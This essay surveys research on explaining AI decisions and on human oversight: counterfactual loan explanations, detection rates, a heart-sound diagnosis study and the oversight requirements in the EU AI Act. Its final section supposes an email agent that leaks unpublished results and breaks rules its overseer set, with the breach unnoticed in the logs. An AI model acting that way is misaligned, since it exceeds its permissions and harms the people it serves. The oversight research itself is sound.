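Doctors can at least compare an explanation with the patient's eye. A person whose loan application a bank has rejected mainly wants to know what to do next. Langer and the computer scientist Isabel Valera lead a project on explanations for people in that position. It has run since 2023 as project A6 of Foundations of Perspicuous Software Systems, a research centre for understandable software. The German Research Foundation (DFG) funds the centre, and Hermanns is its spokesperson.

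The project starts from counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the system to reach another decision. Suppose a bank's model gives one point for every 1,000 euros of yearly income and two for every year in the current job. It subtracts one point for every 1,000 euros of debt and approves anyone with at least 50 points. A woman who earns 45,000 euros, has been in her job for four years and owes 10,000 euros gets 45 + 8 − 10 = 43 points, so the bank rejects her. One counterfactual explanation is that she would have received the loan if she had earned 52,000 euros. Another is that she would have received it if she had owed 3,000 euros.

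Real models are too complicated for this arithmetic, so a program has to search for an answer. If *x* stands for the applicant's data and *f* for the model, the program typically looks for the *x′* closest to *x* for which *f*(*x′*) is an approval. Somebody has to decide what "closest" means, such as how much income counts as equal to a year in a job. The method is appealing because the applicant gets one sentence about her own case and does not need to know how the model works.

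The sentence may still be useless to her. She cannot give herself a raise of 7,000 euros. She could look for a better-paid job, but starting one would reset her years in the job to zero. With an income of 52,000 euros, she would then have 52 + 0 − 10 = 42 points, one fewer than before. The explanation was correct, but following it would lower her score because the program changed only her income. Other counterfactuals are impossible to follow, such as one that requires an applicant to be younger.

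Whether she can follow the advice also depends on circumstances that may not appear in the bank's data. Someone with savings can easily pay off 7,000 euros, but it may take years for someone who supports a family. According to DFG's *Contextualised Actionable Explications*, the project aims to produce explanations that identify reasons that are relevant to the decision and that people can feasibly act on. The project is developing the mathematics for this and running experiments to test whether different stakeholders find the results useful.

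Perspicuous Computing lists Hunsicker, Felix Kares and Nadine Schlicker among the researchers on its project *Contextualised Actionable Explications* (A6). In 2025 Hunsicker, Cornelius König and Langer published a related study of how people choose between accuracy and transparency in AI systems, though König does not assign it to A6 in his list of publications.

Other researchers have studied how to measure whether advice is usable. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) calls an explanation actionable if people can use it to identify what to do to change the decision, a definition adapted from patient education. The researchers tested their tool on loan decisions and on predictions that an employee would resign. In both settings, they compared counterfactual explanations with explanations that present a typical case and explanations that directly state what to do.

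Some philosophers doubt that feasible advice is the right goal. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that explanations designed to give such advice have ethical downsides and invite manipulation. The loan example suggests how this could happen. Several counterfactuals are true at once, and the bank chooses which one the applicant sees. If it tells her to pay off 7,000 euros of debt, she has something to do and no reason to ask why the model favors people who stay in one job. That rule may count against anyone who has taken time out to raise children, so a regulator would want to know about it, and the applicant might too.

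## When human oversight of AI works

The bank in the loan example could reassure the rejected applicant that an employee checks every decision its model makes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argued that such reassurances are mostly empty. Green, of the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about human oversight of algorithms in government. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, others require that staff keep their discretion, and a few require "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. All of them rely on people being able to supervise algorithms, but Green found that most research suggests they can't.

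London police using live facial recognition, for example, thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges overrule software that scores defendants' risk before trial, but often to detain people it recommended releasing. Green sees an underlying mismatch in adopting an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff and then asking the same staff to find its mistakes.

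Green also objects that human oversight can shift blame onto the people using a system. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green writes that the officers could have investigated better, but they had not chosen the software. He proposes "institutional oversight" instead, which would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it, and win public approval before using it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) agrees that adding a person does not in itself improve outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability.

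### What an overseer needs

Langer and his collaborators accept much of this evidence. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Langer and their co-authors reply that both critics and supporters need to define effective oversight before they can judge whether it is possible. They point out that people have sometimes caught a system's errors. Green himself mentions a case in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many mistaken risk scores. Sterz and her co-authors name four things an overseer needs, and the example of the recruiter with two hundred applications and a ranking program is a good test of them.

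She has causal power if she can change what happens to an applicant, for example by moving someone up the list, even if she can't alter the program. If the program has already sent the rejections, or the company routinely ignores her changes, she has only what the paper calls a pseudo-option.

Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and to know what to do about it. A recruiter who sees only names and scores does not have it. Explanations might help, but the optometrists followed more wrong advice when it came with explanations. Sterz and her co-authors also suggest a tool that sets aside the applicants whom the program has obviously treated fairly, so that the recruiter has fewer cases to check. The recruiter would then depend on a second program and would not see the cases it wrongly set aside.

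The overseer also needs self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this away, as can a job dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander.

Fitting intentions may be the hardest condition to meet in hiring. The recruiter has to want to reduce the risks, but her employer may also expect her to invite only the best candidates. If the only remedy for an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, she cannot do both jobs well. Having to write a report after every override could also discourage her from overriding anything.

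Sterz and her co-authors argue that a person with the first three of these is morally responsible for reducing the risk. This partly answers Green. An employer who appoints a recruiter but gives her no real power over the outcome has not made her responsible for it, whatever her job description says, though the employer can still blame her.

The conditions are also vague, because how much knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the context, and the paper doesn't specify how effective an overseer has to be. If "sufficient" means enough to catch the errors that matter, the definition is close to circular, since oversight then works when the overseer can make it work. The conditions are more useful as a checklist for finding problems. Comparing them with Article 14, for instance, reveals two gaps in the law. It barely addresses an overseer's intentions, and it requires her to be able to interpret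 the system's output but does not mention the input. A recruiter might understand a score without knowing that the program had misread the CV.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory to measure how well the recruiter does. Psychologists use this theory to describe how people tell a signal from noise. Here, the signal is an error in the AI's output. Overriding a wrong output is a hit, letting it pass is a miss, and overriding a correct output is a false alarm.

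Two things determine how often each happens. Sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Her response threshold is how much evidence of an error she needs before she acts. A suspicious recruiter and a trusting one may be equally sensitive, but the suspicious one will have more hits and more false alarms. Psychologists often calculate sensitivity as

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

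where *z* converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. With 80 percent hits and 20 percent false alarms, *d′* is 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68. With 50 percent hits and about 4.6 percent false alarms, it is 0 − (−1.68), which is the same. Only the threshold has changed.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and that every wrongful override creates a new error.

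| | Wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs overridden | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Low threshold (80% hits, 20% false alarms) | 40 | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| High threshold (50% hits, about 4.6% false alarms) | 25 | 25 | about 44 | about 69 |

Both overseers introduce more errors than they remove. The one with the low threshold catches four in five errors, but she also overrides a fifth of the correct outputs, which are nineteen times as common as the wrong ones. An even higher threshold would help only a little. At this sensitivity, the best possible overseer catches about nine of the 50 errors and wrongly overrides four or five correct outputs, for a net saving of four or five errors. To do much better, she would have to get better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

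The result depends on treating all errors as equally bad. If the recruiter's suspicion only leads a colleague to take a second look, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. In medicine, missing a haemorrhage is usually far worse than checking a healthy patient twice. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives formulas for the best threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of error is, on sensitivity and on how common the signal is. An interface can also move the threshold without anyone noticing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that evaluations that measure only accuracy and agreement with the AI miss such shifts.

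Errors are harder to count when they are unfair outputs. A diagnosis can, at least in principle, be checked against whether the patient has the disease, but an overseer has to choose a standard of fairness before calling an output unfair. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the program recommends interviewing 20 of the men and 10 of the women. That is unfair if men and women should have the same chance of an interview. If only equally qualified men and women should have the same chance, it depends on the applicants' qualifications. Leaving the program's ranking alone can therefore be a miss by one standard and correct by the other, and researchers have shown that some standards of fairness cannot all be met at once.

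The recruiter would not see the pattern in any single application either, because each of the 90 rejected women might have a plausible reason for her low score. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also raise a legal question in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The provider builds the program with some idea of fairness, and the Act does not make clear whether an overseer at the employer has to accept that idea.

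### Doctors and a failing heart-sound system

Langer's group has since produced some of the best evidence for Green's side. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians notice when an AI system malfunctions. Their 48 participants, more than a third of them medical students in their final year, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The instructions put the system's accuracy at 96 percent. Its recommendations were actually right for 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the second ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound also did not match the recording.

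The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first ten recordings to 58 percent in the last ten, where doing the opposite of what the system recommended would have been right every time. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

Half the participants had to classify each recording themselves before they saw the recommendation. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing and hope it keeps people from relying on the system, but it did not help here. These physicians' first judgments were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but many then gave up correct answers for the system's wrong ones. In the last ten recordings, this group was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation first.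 Judging first had looked more promising in Langer's 2021 hiring experiment, but the ranking in that experiment was always right.

This may be partly because the physicians lost confidence in their own judgment faster than they lost trust in the system. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led the physicians to doubt themselves instead of the system. Unlike in a real clinic, the physicians never met a patient, and the system failed faster and more completely than most real ones would. A slower failure could be even harder to notice, especially for a tired doctor.

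Once the system had begun to fail, the physicians using it were more accurate than the system alone, so they did catch some of its errors, but they would have been even more accurate without it.

### The Dagstuhl seminar and the layers of oversight

A physician who listens to one patient's heart at a time cannot easily notice a falling success rate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers could do this better, using software that tracks results across many patients. Langer had already worked on dividing up oversight in this way at the Dagstuhl seminar, held from 29 June to 4 July 2025, which he organised with four computer scientists. Psychologists, lawyers and philosophers also took part. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report that a working group on hiring distinguished the risk to an individual applicant from discrimination that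 builds up over time, and looked for ways to detect each.

The participants agreed that effective oversight is possible "but by no means trivial", according to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Oversight of AI, can it work?* They thought a doctor must not only make the final diagnosis but also be willing and able to question the AI, even when agreeing with it is much less work.

In *Keeping an eye on AI*, the framework that came out of the seminar, overseers intervene when professional judgment, fixed criteria or the law requires it. They are effective to the extent that they reduce the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, the overseer who left 200 errors failed, even if she was conscientious.

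Gaube, Langer and their co-authors separate working with the AI from overseeing that work. In their example, a hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in brain scans. The tool marks suspicious areas and estimates the probability of a haemorrhage, and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. The scan, the tool, the radiologist and the hospital's rules for using the tool all belong to the task layer. The oversight layer includes the people who check this work, such as a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, along with their software and the time the hospital gives them.

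The oversight layer often needs further division:

- In real-time oversight, someone corrects a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist fixes an error in the AI's report on one patient.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns over many cases. A developer might notice that the tool has become less accurate since the hospital introduced it, and retrain it.
- Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to order the retraining.

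One person can hold several of these roles. The radiologist who uses the tool can also oversee it by overriding a wrong result and reporting the problem to the developer. This is convenient for a short-staffed hospital, but it risks the same role conflict as the recruiter's.

Discrimination in hiring is easier to find at the systemic level, where someone can compare the results for hundreds of men and women. These wider layers bring the framework closer to Green's institutional oversight, though he would require an agency to justify the algorithm before using it. The framework comes with a template for planning oversight, which its developers tried out on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people officially in charge might each leave a problem to the other. Planners still need a trial to find out whether their plan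 prevents harm, because a completed template can only show that it makes sense on paper.

### Oversight as a job

During the seminar, participants also invented episodes of the dystopian television series *Black Mirror*. One was about a border agent whose job AI has reduced to a formality. He burns out while new rules keep him officially responsible. Cedric Faas, a researcher in Feit's field at Saarland University, has led two studies with her and Langer on how to prevent something similar from happening to real overseers.

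In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) used an AI system that graded student tests as their test case. They held workshops with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science. The participants had 20 minutes to check the points a language model had given 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrated on borderline cases, and liked these approaches better. Some picked tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which may keep an overseer motivated but is a poor way to find errors.

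The groups then designed their ideal screen on paper. They wanted to know exactly what their job was and how the AI reached its decisions, to contribute something meaningful, and to exchange views with colleagues and the AI. Faas and his colleagues combined these wishes with SMART, a model from work psychology in which good work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery and autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. They came up with twelve considerations for designers. The workshops did not test whether a screen built this way helps anyone catch more errors.

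Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied oversight in a real job in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, following eight tutors of a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant chatted with the course's 159 students about their exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five of these conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behaviour. The researchers sat in on the tutors' twelve weekly meetings, ran two rounds of workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

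The tutors found the work tolerable and had enough freedom in how they did it. They disliked its repetitiveness, felt cut off from the students and from one another, and could not see whether their comments changed anything. Towards the end of the course, the researchers made six changes to the software. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating. The tutors also valued a feature for sharing conversations with each other, but they remained unsure whether their comments mattered.

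The tutors had good reason to be unsure. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before they affected students, and the team used them only once to update the assistant. The tutors therefore had little of what the 2024 paper calls causal power, and a filter could not give them more. Faas and his colleagues conclude that no screen design can make up for a missing link between what overseers do and what the system does afterwards. Eight tutors on one course are too few to support general claims about interfaces, but this conclusion hardly depends on the sample.

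### Testing for compliance

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Baum and Veronika Lazar of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security compare two ways to check whether a company complies with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for instance, that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Or the company could run an experiment to count the errors that overseers catch while monitoring the system for a set time.

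Checklists take little effort, but a company could meet every item and still employ the overseer who leaves 200 errors where there would have been 50. An experiment would reveal this problem. For the ranking program, the company could plant known mistakes and record how many she catches and how often she raises false alarms. Such experiments take time and people who know how to run them, and the results may not apply to another workplace, or even to the same one after a software update. An experiment also cannot settle what counts as an unfair ranking.

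Langer, Baum and Lazar want something in between, such as a checklist first and an experiment where the answers are unclear. They conclude that the law needs testable standards informed by psychological research. Without such standards, they warn, companies cannot know whether they are complying, which is hardest on small firms without a compliance department. Almost any form of oversight could also pass, since a company can always argue afterwards that its own was the best possible.

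### When the AI acts on its own

All these proposals assume an output that somebody can check. AI agents, which plan and carry out long series of actions with little supervision, make that assumption doubtful. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), a philosophical paper that Langer and Laux co-wrote, gives the example of a research group leader whose agent handles her correspondence. It answers messages, arranges meetings and turns down requests, dozens an hour. If she approved every action, she might as well write the emails herself. If she looked only at monthly patterns, she could find out too late that the agent had been revealing unpublished results.

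They propose that she do much of the overseeing in advance. She writes what they call a normative agenda, which sets out the rules and values the agent must follow and when it must stop and ask her. For example, the agent might be free to schedule meetings but have to pass every message from a journalist on to her. Afterwards, she reads the logs and the agent's stated reasons, and revises the agenda. She still watches and intervenes, but the agenda determines when she needs to.

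This can go wrong if she forgets a rule, the system doesn't represent it as she meant it, the agent breaks it, or she overlooks the breach in the logs. Overlooking a breach is the same detection problem as before, but with a longer record to search.

Baum and colleagues conclude that their proposal is "arguably in line with" Article 14, although the article concerns oversight during use and their rules are written beforehand. They reason that each assignment begins with instructions, so setting the agenda is part of using the agent. No court has had reason to decide the question, since the duty does not yet apply.

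They also argue that the group leader must answer for what the agent does even when she is not at fault, because she could have taken precautions. This seems reasonable for someone who chose the agent and wrote its rules, but less so for an employee whose company gives her an agent with the rules already written, and who may have had no more say than the officers in Detroit.
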